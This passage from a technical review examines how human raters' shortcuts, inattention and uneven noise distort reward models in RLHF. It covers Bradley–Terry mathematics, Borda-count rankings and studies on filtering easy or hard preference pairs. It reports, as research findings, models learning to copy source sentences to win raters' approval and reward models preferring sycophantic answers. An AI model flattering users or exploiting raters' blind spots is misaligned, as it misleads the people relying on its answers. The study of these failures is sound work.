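Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Their instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries were entirely accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. Raters therefore had good reason to prefer copying to the main alternative.

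Accuracy doesn't easily explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since it is easy to see that a sentence appears in the source. A rater who tests a program only with simple inputs takes a similar shortcut. The researchers did not observe raters using copying this way, and some of the human summaries may have been poor.

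If raters shared a shortcut, they should have agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. On Reddit summaries, two raters picked the same best summary 46% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues report the agreement between a rater and a researcher as 38% in one place and 46% in another, so their data don't show whether raters shared a shortcut.

### Inattention and the use of AI

Some raters barely check. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowd workers to compare short AI-written hotel highlights with the hotel's description and mark any errors. Each worker received ten items, two of which were attention checks with an obvious mistake, such as views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of workers passed, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

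This figure probably reflects the task as well as the workers. In an earlier dataset of hotel highlights, 30 people sorted each item into one of four categories, such as "no errors", and about two thirds of them passed a single attention check. Marking the exact passage with an error takes more work than choosing a category. In the experiments on assertiveness, raters rated the response with the wrong prompt lower more than 97% of the time.

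The hotel workers' most common fault was marking errors that weren't there. Specialists at the company reviewed a sample and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported. Difficulty made these workers too suspicious, unlike the raters who trusted confident answers too much. A developer therefore can't assume that harder checking always leads raters to accept more errors.

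Tight deadlines can leave raters little time to look anything up. One rater of Google's Gemini models told the *Guardian* that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, according to an extract in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. This is only one person's account.

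Other raters hand the work to an AI system. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on September 22, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of them said it happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

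The article doesn't give a figure for how common AI use is among contractors or show that they use it more on hard tasks. The one who admitted it spoke of needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published the week before, describes a project in which contractors had to summarize what a user wanted, then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. Reviewers can check written critiques for repetitive words and AI-style punctuation, and they also look for very fast work. If a rater only clicks on the better response, speed is the only one of these signs they can check.

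Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same errors. They may then agree more often even as their labels become less accurate, and a developer who uses human raters to avoid the biases of AI graders will get those biases anyway.

Cox also interviewed a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst. Random choices add noise, much like the 10% of responses that Christiano and colleagues assumed were random. Choosing the worst response reverses the label, but one person doing so among hundreds would have little effect.

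### Whether raters use cues more on harder items

Most of this evidence shows that raters use a visible cue or miss errors. Much less of it shows that they use the cue more when checking is harder, which is what the calculation above predicts.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. Five crowd workers judged each pair of responses to a user's misconception, one truthful and one sycophantic (agreeing with the user). They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became more difficult. On the most difficult ones, the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

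These results fit the prediction, but purely random error could explain them more simply, since it would also bring preferences closer to an even split as difficulty rises. To show that the cue itself was gaining influence, Sharma and colleagues would have needed a second set of equally difficult pairs without the cue.

In the experiment on assertiveness, Hosking and colleagues asked raters about several kinds of error in the same responses. Judging relevance requires only the prompt and the response, and crowd workers' judgments of it were close to the researchers'. Both groups marked 14.6% of cautious responses as irrelevant, while crowd workers marked 3.9% of assertive ones and the researchers 5.3%. Factual errors take more effort to check, and the gap between the two groups on these errors grew from 5 points for cautious responses to 22 for assertive ones. This suggests that tone matters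 more where checking is harder. However, assertive responses also seemed less repetitive to crowd workers than they were, even though repetition is fairly easy to see.

Two other studies report observations but no numbers. Kabir and colleagues noticed that participants often missed errors when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation. Schmidtová and colleagues saw more false alarms with longer hotel descriptions, but different workers judged the long and short ones.

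Raters' preference for a feature of an answer is also weak evidence of error unless a study establishes when that feature is appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three preference datasets, preferred responses were only somewhat more validating of the user on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

None of these studies varied the cue and the difficulty independently. A researcher could do so by taking pairs with gold labels, making some harder to check, and randomly assigning a confident tone to either the correct or the wrong response. If raters rely more on tone when checking is harder, tone should shift their choices most on the hard pairs. If the effect is strong enough, confident wrong responses should win more than half the votes on those pairs, which random error alone would not produce.

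## How uneven noise changes the fitted reward

Rater errors affect an AI system only through the scores the reward model learns, and the harm depends less on the number of errors than on which comparisons they affect. Random errors that are equally likely on every comparison shrink the differences between scores but leave the responses in the right order. If the errors are instead concentrated in comparisons involving particular responses, the model can score a worse response above a better one, even when most raters choose correctly on every pair.

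The calculations below assume that the developer has as many comparisons as needed and a network flexible enough to give each response whatever score fits best. Any remaining error therefore comes from fitting a formula with uniform noise to choices whose noise varies.

### Equal flips on every comparison

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but each recorded choice has the same flip probability ε. Write Δ for the quality gap. The better response then wins with probability

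P = (1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ)

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on combining feedback from several experts, lists this formula among earlier models of crowd workers, with a separate error rate for each worker. A reward model that makes no allowance for flips takes P at face value and fits a gap of log[P / (1 − P)]. With ε at 10%, the results are as follows:

| True gap | Better response wins, no flips | Better response wins, 10% flips | Fitted gap |
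|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.0 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 90% | 2.2 |

Small reward gaps shrink by about a fifth, and large ones by much more. Raters prefer the better response at most 90% of the time, which caps the fitted gap at 2.2, so the reward model can barely distinguish a bad answer from a disastrous one.

The table treats each pair separately. With several responses, each needs one score for all its comparisons, and the shrunken gaps are inconsistent with each other. If three responses have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, the choices imply gaps of 1.4 between neighbors, which sum to 2.8, but a gap of only 2.0 between the best and the worst. The best fit is a compromise, with gaps of 1.2 between neighbors and 2.4 overall.

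Flipping labels at a constant rate ε doesn't change which of two responses wins more often, as long as ε is below one half. The flips multiply every difference between two probabilities by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below one half. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows this scaling for yes-or-no labels in general.

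Random choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula don't distort the fitted reward, but they raise the amount of data needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with 300,000 comparisons in which this kind of noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The scaling trend from the noise-free runs persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage, since a third of the labels can be wrong without much harm to the result.

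### Noise that depends on the prompt

Now let the rationality coefficient β differ between prompts. One prompt is a short factual question with β = 1. The other asks for a long proof, and both proofs are equally hard to check, so β = 0.25. On each prompt, one response is better than the other by 2 units. Raters choose correctly 88% of the time on the factual question and 62% of the time on the proof. The gap that best explains a 62–38 split is 0.5, because a standard reward model learns

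learned gap = β · (true gap)

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same model and note that the gap can't be separated from the noise using choices alone. A learned gap of 0.5 may mean that two answers are nearly equal and raters judged them reliably, or that they are far apart and raters judged them unreliably.

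Within each prompt, the fitted reward still puts the responses in the right order, and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are correct. That is enough for some uses of a reward model, such as generating 20 answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues argue that for this kind of optimization, a reward model only has to preserve the order of the true rewards.

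Reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps, because it weighs each gain in score against the cost of moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y) / τ)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by e^(learned gap / τ). With τ = 0.5, the two prompts come out very differently:

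| | Factual question | Long proof |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 2 | 2 |
| β | 1 | 0.25 |
| Raters choose correctly | 88% | 62% |
| Learned gap | 2 | 0.5 |
| Odds of the better response rise | 55-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Its share of the two after training, from 50% | 98% | 73% |
| Its share of the two after training, from 10% | 86% | 23% |

If the model starts out giving the better response only 10% of the time, training makes it give that response most of the time on the factual question but still less than half the time on the proof. Khorasani and colleagues explain that the implied reward in direct preference optimization is the penalty weight times the log-ratio of new to old probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt, so a smaller learned gap also means a smaller change in the model under that method.

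Shrinking the reward has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. Training on the shrunken reward with τ = 0.5 gives the same result as training on the true reward with τ = 2. On the proof, where raters struggled, the penalty for moving away from the model's starting behavior is in effect four times as strong.

Some of this caution makes sense when data are scarce. Measuring a learned gap of 0.5 with the same relative precision as a gap of 2 takes about seven times as many comparisons. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, also show that a given error in the reward does less harm when preferences are clear. They bound the quality lost by always picking the response with the highest fitted score. Without any assumption about how clear preferences are, a thousandfold cut in the reward model's squared error lowers the bound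 only tenfold. In the limit where the best response always wins by a clear margin, the same cut lowers the bound a thousandfold. These are upper limits, so actual losses could differ less. With ample data, though, the developer knows which proof is better as surely as which factual answer is better, so extra caution is no longer justified.

Unequal gaps also distort trade-offs between prompts, because the same network answers all of them. Suppose a change to the model raises quality by 1 unit on factual questions and lowers it by 3 units on an equal number of proofs. For each pair of one question and one proof, total quality falls by 2 units but total learned reward rises by 0.25, so training would favor the change.

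#### What per-prompt normalization does

Some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale the rewards for each prompt separately. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used one, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Let m and d be the average and standard deviation of true quality in the group. If every learned score is β times the true score plus some constant c, then

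normalized score = (βr + c − (βm + c)) / (βd) = (r − m) / d

and β cancels. If half the sampled responses are the better one and half the worse, their normalized scores are +1 and −1 for both the factual question and the proof. Both prompts now push the model equally hard.

Normalization also removes real differences in the size of quality gaps. Two polite emails whose true qualities differ by 0.1 also get scores of +1 and −1, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. The learned scores can't be used alone to tell whether a small gap is truly small or is a large gap that noise has shrunk.

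With limited data, normalization also amplifies the reward model's own mistakes. Suppose each learned score has an estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reward model will then put the two responses in the wrong order about 12% of the time when the learned gap should be 0.5, but almost never when it should be 2. Without normalization, most of these reversed gaps are small and do little harm. Normalization makes each one as large as any other gap. Dividing every score by one standard deviation for the whole dataset avoids this problem but leaves the original one, since it rescales all prompts alike.

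### Noise that depends on the response

Two responses to the same prompt can also differ in how hard they are to check. One answer to a tax question might state a figure that the rater can look up, while another works through several pages of exceptions. A single β for the prompt can't describe this difference, and the fitted reward may no longer rank the responses in the correct order.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out which order the Bradley–Terry model produces instead. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including momentary misjudgments of a response and the rater's identity and tastes. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option is preferred to the others. The name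 comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each pair of options has a fixed probability that one beats the other, whichever comes first on the screen.
- Raters compare all pairs equally often.
- The number of comparisons is unlimited.
- The fit can give each option any score, with a small penalty on large scores if the problem would otherwise have no solution.

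Without the penalty, the loss is lowest when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so if one option won more often than another but had the same score or a lower one, its predicted wins would fall short, and raising its score would improve the fit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that these equations have only one solution. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores therefore depend only on each option's average win rate.

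#### A good response that is hard to check

Suppose a rater perceives the true quality μ of each response plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Response i then beats response j with probability

P(i beats j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(si² + sj²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take three responses to one prompt:

| Response | True quality | Noise (s) | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
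|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, easy to check | 1 | 0.5 | – | 43% | 92% | 0.68 |
| B: better, hard to check | 1.5 | 3 | 57% | – | 69% | 0.63 |
| C: poor, easy to check | 0 | 0.5 | 8% | 31% | – | 0.19 |

B is the best response and beats A in 57% of their direct comparisons, but A has the higher Borda count. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.5 for A, 1.3 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that A will beat B 54% of the time, although A actually wins only 43%.

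The fitted ranking is wrong even though the majority is right on all three pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen. It happens here because the three win rates don't fit on a single scale. Under Bradley–Terry, a 92% win rate puts A about 2.4 above C, and a 57% win rate puts B about 0.3 above A. B should then be about 2.7 above C, but its 69% win rate against C implies a gap of only 0.8. The fitted rewards compromise between these gaps and place B too low.

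The order reverses only when B's noise exceeds about 2.2, more than four times that of A. Below that level, B correctly ranks first, but its lead is too small.

Majority votes can help here, because most raters are right on every pair. If three independent raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, A still leads by 0.69 to 0.68. With five raters, B leads by 0.72 to 0.69.

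#### A bad response that is hard to check

If we replace B with a response D that has a true quality of −0.5 and the same noise of 3, D is the worst of the three and loses to C 57% of the time. The reward model still ranks D above C, because D has a Borda count of 0.37 and C has only 0.32.

The more random noise there is in raters' judgments of a response, the closer its win rates come to one half and the closer its score comes to the middle of the group. Random noise therefore lowers the scores of good responses that are hard to check and raises the scores of bad ones that are hard to check.

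Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile among all the options, taken over the hidden context. This helps explain why errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a rater overestimates a response that is already near the top, its percentile can rise only a little, but if the rater underestimates it by the same amount, it may fall to the bottom. The reverse is true for a response near the bottom.

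Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1, with an average value of a. Options below 0.8 always had that value. Options from 0.8 upward had a value of either 2a or zero, with equal probability, which could represent raters who badly overrate or underrate them. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values. By the Borda formula, the best option, with an average value of 1, ranks level with an easily judged option worth 0.45. Real noise is unlikely to be so extreme, but the experiment confirms that a network trained in the usual way behaves as the theorem predicts.

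### The effect of the comparison pool

A Borda count averages over opponents, so the order of two responses can depend on which other responses raters compared them with. To illustrate this, we can add a response E that is excellent and easy to check, with a true quality of 3 and noise of 0.5. The table shows how A and B rank in different pools.

| Other responses in the pool | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Ranked higher |
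|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.57 | B |
| C | 0.68 | 0.63 | A |
| E | 0.22 | 0.44 | B |
| C and E | 0.45 | 0.52 | B |
| Two copies of C, and E | 0.57 | 0.56 | A |

A and B are the same in every row. Against weak opponents, A does better because it wins reliably, while noise sometimes makes B lose. B does better against strong opponents because noise sometimes lets it win. The same noise can therefore hurt a response in a weak pool and help it in a strong one.

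The last two rows differ only by a near-duplicate of C. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is not robust to such additions, and illustrate this with answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original data gave its highest average score to answers about romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, answers about art had the highest average score. The raters differed in taste, not accuracy. The researchers also built the example to show the effect, so it isn't evidence of how often duplicates matter in practice.

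The Borda theorem assumes that raters compare every response with every other, but each answer in the Paris experiment appeared only once, as in most real datasets. The network still behaved broadly as the theory suggests, presumably because it pooled the results of similar answers. For a real reward model, the "responses" in the calculations are probably best understood as kinds of response, such as long derivations or short factual replies.

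Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, and in their experiment this kept the topic scores roughly stable. Such weights can stop duplicates from skewing the pool, but they don't remove unequal noise, so B would still lose to A in a pool where A, B and C had equal weight.

### When the order survives

Siththaranjan and colleagues give one set of conditions under which fitting recovers the order of average quality. The errors must be independent and have the same distribution for every response, and the difference between two errors must be able to take values arbitrarily close to zero. Normal or uniform errors can meet these conditions, so the distribution need not be the logistic one behind Bradley–Terry. For recovering this order, the wrong shape of noise matters far less than noise that varies in amount between responses.

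The result applies to each prompt separately, so some prompts can be much harder than others. But the responses to the same prompt must be equally hard to judge. This may be true of two long proofs of similar style, but probably not of a long proof and a one-line answer.

Menon and colleagues study when a classifier can still learn from yes-or-no labels if some are flipped. The chance of a flip may vary freely from item to item. If that chance is below one half for every item, and the same whether the true label is yes or no, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. A sufficiently flexible model trained on noisy comparisons can therefore still predict the better response in each pair.

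Their guarantee weakens as f, the highest flip rate of any item, approaches one half. A classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1 / (1 − 2f) times its excess error on noisy ones. This multiplier is 5 when f is 40% and 50 when f is 49%. A small error in fitting the noisy data could therefore do much more harm when the labels on some items are close to random.

This result is consistent with the example of A, B and C, where raters chose correctly more than half the time on every pair and the reward model still got the order wrong. Menon and colleagues assume a classifier that can treat each item separately, and they caution that the result may fail for a more restricted one. A reward model is restricted because it gives each response a single score to use in every comparison. It can't represent B narrowly beating A while also beating C much less reliably than A does.

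Ranking requires a stronger condition. Menon and colleagues show that items keep their order by true probability of a "yes" label if flips are most common where that probability is near one half and become rarer toward either extreme. If "yes" and "no" labels flip at different rates, the difference between those rates must also follow a certain pattern. Without this condition the order can change. Suppose one item has a true probability of 90% and a flip rate of 40%, and another has a true probability of 70% and a flip rate of 5%. After the flips, the first has a 58% probability of a "yes" label and the second has 68%.

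This also applies to responses in an alternative reward model from Sun and colleagues. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without looking at the opponent, and use the result as the reward. The classifier in effect estimates each response's average win rate, so it should misplace B just as Bradley–Terry does. The example also fails the condition for ranking. With perfect raters, B would win all its comparisons and A would win half, so the condition requires flips to be rarer for B, but they affect 37% of B's comparisons and 26% of A's.

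Menon and colleagues call noise that peaks near one half a reasonable model of human labeling, because people make more mistakes on intrinsically hard items. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, flipping labels most often on ambiguous images, where a 0 looked like a 9. A linear classifier got 90% of new images right when 27% of the labels were flipped, and 74% when 38% were flipped.

That assumption fits close comparisons but not responses that are hard to check. Sun and colleagues similarly assume, for reward models, that a rater's accuracy depends only on the quality gap and rises with it. In the example, B is better than C by 1.5 and A is better than C by 1, yet raters are right 69% of the time about B and C and 92% of the time about A and C. Guarantees that rely on accuracy rising with the gap do not cover such data.

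Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons, however many, can recover the ranking of responses by average quality in every case. A method also has to make assumptions about the noise. Their distributional preference learning does this by fitting a spread as well as an average for each response.

### Systematic error

Random noise can drag a response toward the middle of the pool but can't carry it past. Systematic error has no such limit. Let b be the average amount by which raters overrate a response. If the remaining error has the same spread everywhere, the Bradley–Terry model learns

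learned gap = (true gap) + (difference in b)

Suppose a correct proof is better than a flawed one by 2 units, but the flawed proof is so fluent that raters overrate it by 3 on average. The learned gap is then −1, and raters choose the correct proof only 27% of the time. With τ = 0.5, training divides the odds of the correct proof by about 7. When β was reduced to 0.25 without any bias, training still raised those odds 2.7-fold.

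Per-prompt normalization doesn't correct the sign of the reward gap, and it can make a small negative gap count as much as a large one. The guarantee for flexible classifiers doesn't apply, because more than half the labels on this pair are wrong.

A bias is easier to find when only one rater has it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* reviews a model that multiplies the score gap by a trust value for each rater, which can be negative. A rater who consistently picks the worse response gets a negative value, so the reversed choices become useful evidence. But the method has to infer which raters are reversed by comparing each rater's choices with scores learned from everyone. If most raters share the bias, the few who notice the flaw in the fluent proof may look unreliable.

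A bias that all raters share cannot be detected from their choices. If raters overrated response D, with quality −0.5, by 2, their choices would not distinguish it from response B, which has quality 1.5 and is judged without bias, given the same noise of 3 for both. A correction for the noise that rightly moved B into first place would then move the overrated D there too.

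## Training on easy comparisons, hard comparisons or both

In the calculations above, the developer had unlimited data. With a limited budget, the developer has to choose which comparisons to collect and which to keep. Suppose a rater follows the choice formula with a known β, and the developer wants to measure the quality gap between two responses to a fixed precision. If P is the chance that the rater picks the better response, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1 / [β² · P · (1 − P)].

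| Kind of comparison | True gap | β | Split between raters | Comparisons needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, easy to check | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | 1 |
| Clear, easy to check | 2 | 1 | 88–12 | 2.4 |
| Clear, hard to check | 2 | 0.25 | 62–38 | 17 |

Each label on the close pair gives as much information as 17 labels on the hard-to-check pair, although raters disagree on both. A developer who sorts data by rater agreement will therefore put the most and the least informative comparisons in the same "hard" group. This may be one reason experiments on hard data have produced conflicting results.

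### An early test with summaries

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, using only pairs that more than one person had judged. The first set had the highest agreement, the second had the lowest, the third matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and the fourth was random. In one low-agreement pair, two summaries of a post about a road trip got 11 votes each, while in one high-agreement pair all 22 votes went to the same summary.

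Gooding and Mansoor trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. They then used the models to score a separate collection of news summaries that experts had rated for four qualities. The table shows how well each model's ranking matched the experts' at the same early point in training. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

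| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Low agreement | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Mixed | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The model trained on high-agreement pairs tracked factual consistency well but coherence much less well. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained on such pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality. The model trained on the mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, which are also the qualities on which experts and non-experts differ most.

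However, the mixed set did worst on factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor also note that their random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, yet the models trained on the two sets differ by 0.35 on factual consistency. That difference is larger than the 0.24 by which the mixed set beat the high-agreement set on coherence. If two similar samples of 2,000 pairs can produce such different results, the mixed set's advantage on coherence may be luck.

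The failure of the low-agreement set is more convincing, but it doesn't show that difficult judgments are useless for training. When 22 people split evenly, either label is arbitrary, so the model had little to learn from.

Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summarizer, which they scored with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. The high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE. ROUGE is a crude test of the qualities at issue, since its correlation with the experts' coherence ratings was only 0.07 to 0.25.

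### Removing hard pairs or keeping only hard pairs

Two papers from 2025 on direct preference optimization (DPO) give opposite advice about hard pairs.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose Selective DPO, which removes the hard pairs. They split the dataset in half, train a model on one half, and measure its loss on each pair in the other half. They then swap the halves and repeat, doing this for three random splits. They average each pair's losses, keep the pairs with the lowest averages, and train the final model on those from easiest to hardest. Models learned to tell the two responses apart in some pairs earlier than in others, and this order was very consistent across runs, so this kind of difficulty is a stable property of a pair.

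Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the hardest 10% of pairs, those in which the chosen response has the smallest lead in implicit reward. They calculate this reward using a separate model that has already gone through preference training, and it depends on how much that training raised the response's probability. They argue that a pair with a small lead changes the model more during training. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−β · gap), where gap is the chosen response's lead and β is a training setting. This factor falls from one half toward zero as the gap grows from zero.

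Both papers tested their methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs labeled by automatic scoring. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers on 805 prompts.

| | Selective DPO | Selection by implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores the pairs | Trained on the other half of the data | Separate model, already aligned |
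| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
| Model trained | Mistral 7B; Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3, based on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Win rate with all the data | 12.5%; 15.5% | 16.8% |
| Win rate with selected data | 28.9%; 25.3% | 19.5% |

The two definitions of difficulty are almost the same, but Selective DPO discards the difficult pairs and Qi and colleagues keep them. The loss in Selective DPO is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the difference in implicit reward, so a pair with a small gap has a high loss. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so those in which the rejected response has the higher implicit reward come first. These pairs also have the highest loss in Selective DPO.

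The papers conflict, at least about what makes a pair useful, but the win-rate evidence for removing hard pairs is stronger. The gains of 10 and 16 points are too large to be chance, and most of the gain remains after the benchmark's correction for length. Qi and colleagues gained 2.7 points over training on all the data, but a random 10% also beat all the data on three of their four datasets. Their selection beat the random 10% on all four, but only by 1 to 2 points, which is within the margin of error for 805 prompts.

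Their results for reward models are better. On RewardBench, a test made of response pairs in which the better one is known, reward models trained on their selection scored 1 to 4 points higher than those trained on a random sample of the same size, for all four datasets. They scored higher than models trained on the full data for only one dataset. For Skywork, one of the other three, accuracy on reasoning was 61% with their selection, 63% with the random sample and 84% with the full data.

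The amount of data could explain part of the conflict. Qi and colleagues also tested a method that favors pairs with a large margin, and it did worse than random selection on UltraFeedback. But they kept only 10% of the data there too, and Gao, Li and colleagues found that keeping too few of the easiest pairs hurts. The best share to keep also depends on the model. On a smaller dataset, it rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A fair test would train the same model on easy, hard and random subsets of equal size.

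Neither measure of difficulty involves a rater. A pair may be hard for a model because it requires arithmetic that anyone with a calculator could check, while a pair containing a fluent but wrong proof may be easy for the model and hard for people.

### What the hard pairs contain

Gao, Li and colleagues looked at examples from the smaller dataset, Argilla. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response was full of giggling and stage directions. Pairs of medium difficulty had correct labels but required skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs looked mislabeled. In one of these, the user asked for punctuation, and the chosen response added an unrequested description of the Alaskan coast.

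To test whether bad labels explained the harm, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. The model didn't improve, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. This test is weaker than it looks, because if half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that half and spoil the other, leaving as many errors as before.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, divided the data more finely. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses. They trained ten reward models on it, averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected response in each pair, and sorted the pairs by that average. They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data separately:

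- The lowest 20% produced models that did worse than chance on validation pairs.
- The next 20% produced models close to chance.
- The remaining 60% helped, but the top tenth was not the best, apparently because the model overfitted to it.

Reversing the labels on the lowest 20% of pairs made them about as useful as normal data. When GPT-4 relabeled the validation pairs, it agreed with the original label on 96% of pairs in the group with the largest gaps, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 16% in the group with the most negative gaps. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, such as a preference for longer answers, so their agreement doesn't prove that the human label was wrong. Still, many of the pairs that are hardest for a model seem to be mislabeled, and the next hardest seem to be close comparisons.

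These results are difficult to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, who also used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. A reward model trained on their 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps scored 70.5% on RewardBench, against 68.0% for a random 10% and 71.1% for all the data. In the study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the lowest tenth did worse than chance. The models used to score the pairs may explain the difference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used models trained on those same labels, so a negative gap meant that a model's scores still contradicted a label after training on it. A model that had not trained on the labels could give a pair a low gap for many other reasons.

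#### Filtering by preference difference

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a first reward model on all the data, keep the pairs with the largest absolute difference between its two scores, and train a second reward model on those pairs. They reason that a single label represents a 95–5 preference well but a 55–45 preference poorly.

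They tested this on HH-RLHF with three language models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the final model's answer to the dataset's chosen response, with each method using its best share of the data.

| Model | All data | Random subset | Filtered by difference | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
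| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% | 50% |

The filter helped every model, although each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points and choosing the best share inflates the results for both kinds of subset. This filter, unlike one based on signed gaps, keeps pairs whose reward scores strongly contradict the label. This suggests that removing close comparisons can help even if some apparent labeling errors remain.

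The reward models' accuracy on test pairs barely changed, but their "calibrated accuracy" improved. Lin and colleagues use this term for the average probability that the model gives to the chosen response. A model trained only on clear differences learns to put larger gaps between the rewards of two responses, so this average can rise even if the model doesn't rank any pair better.

### Random flips

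In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) added noise to four datasets by flipping randomly selected labels, then trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They report that accuracy changes little until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. At 30%, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy.

The lower end of that range can be close to chance, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means an accuracy of about 55%. But most of the results were above 90%, so the general finding holds.

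Meanwhile, the models' confidence fell, with predicted probabilities moving toward 50%. This is expected from the formula for equal flips, under which the fitted gap can't exceed 0.85 when 30% of labels are flipped. The lower confidence was partly an improvement, since the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

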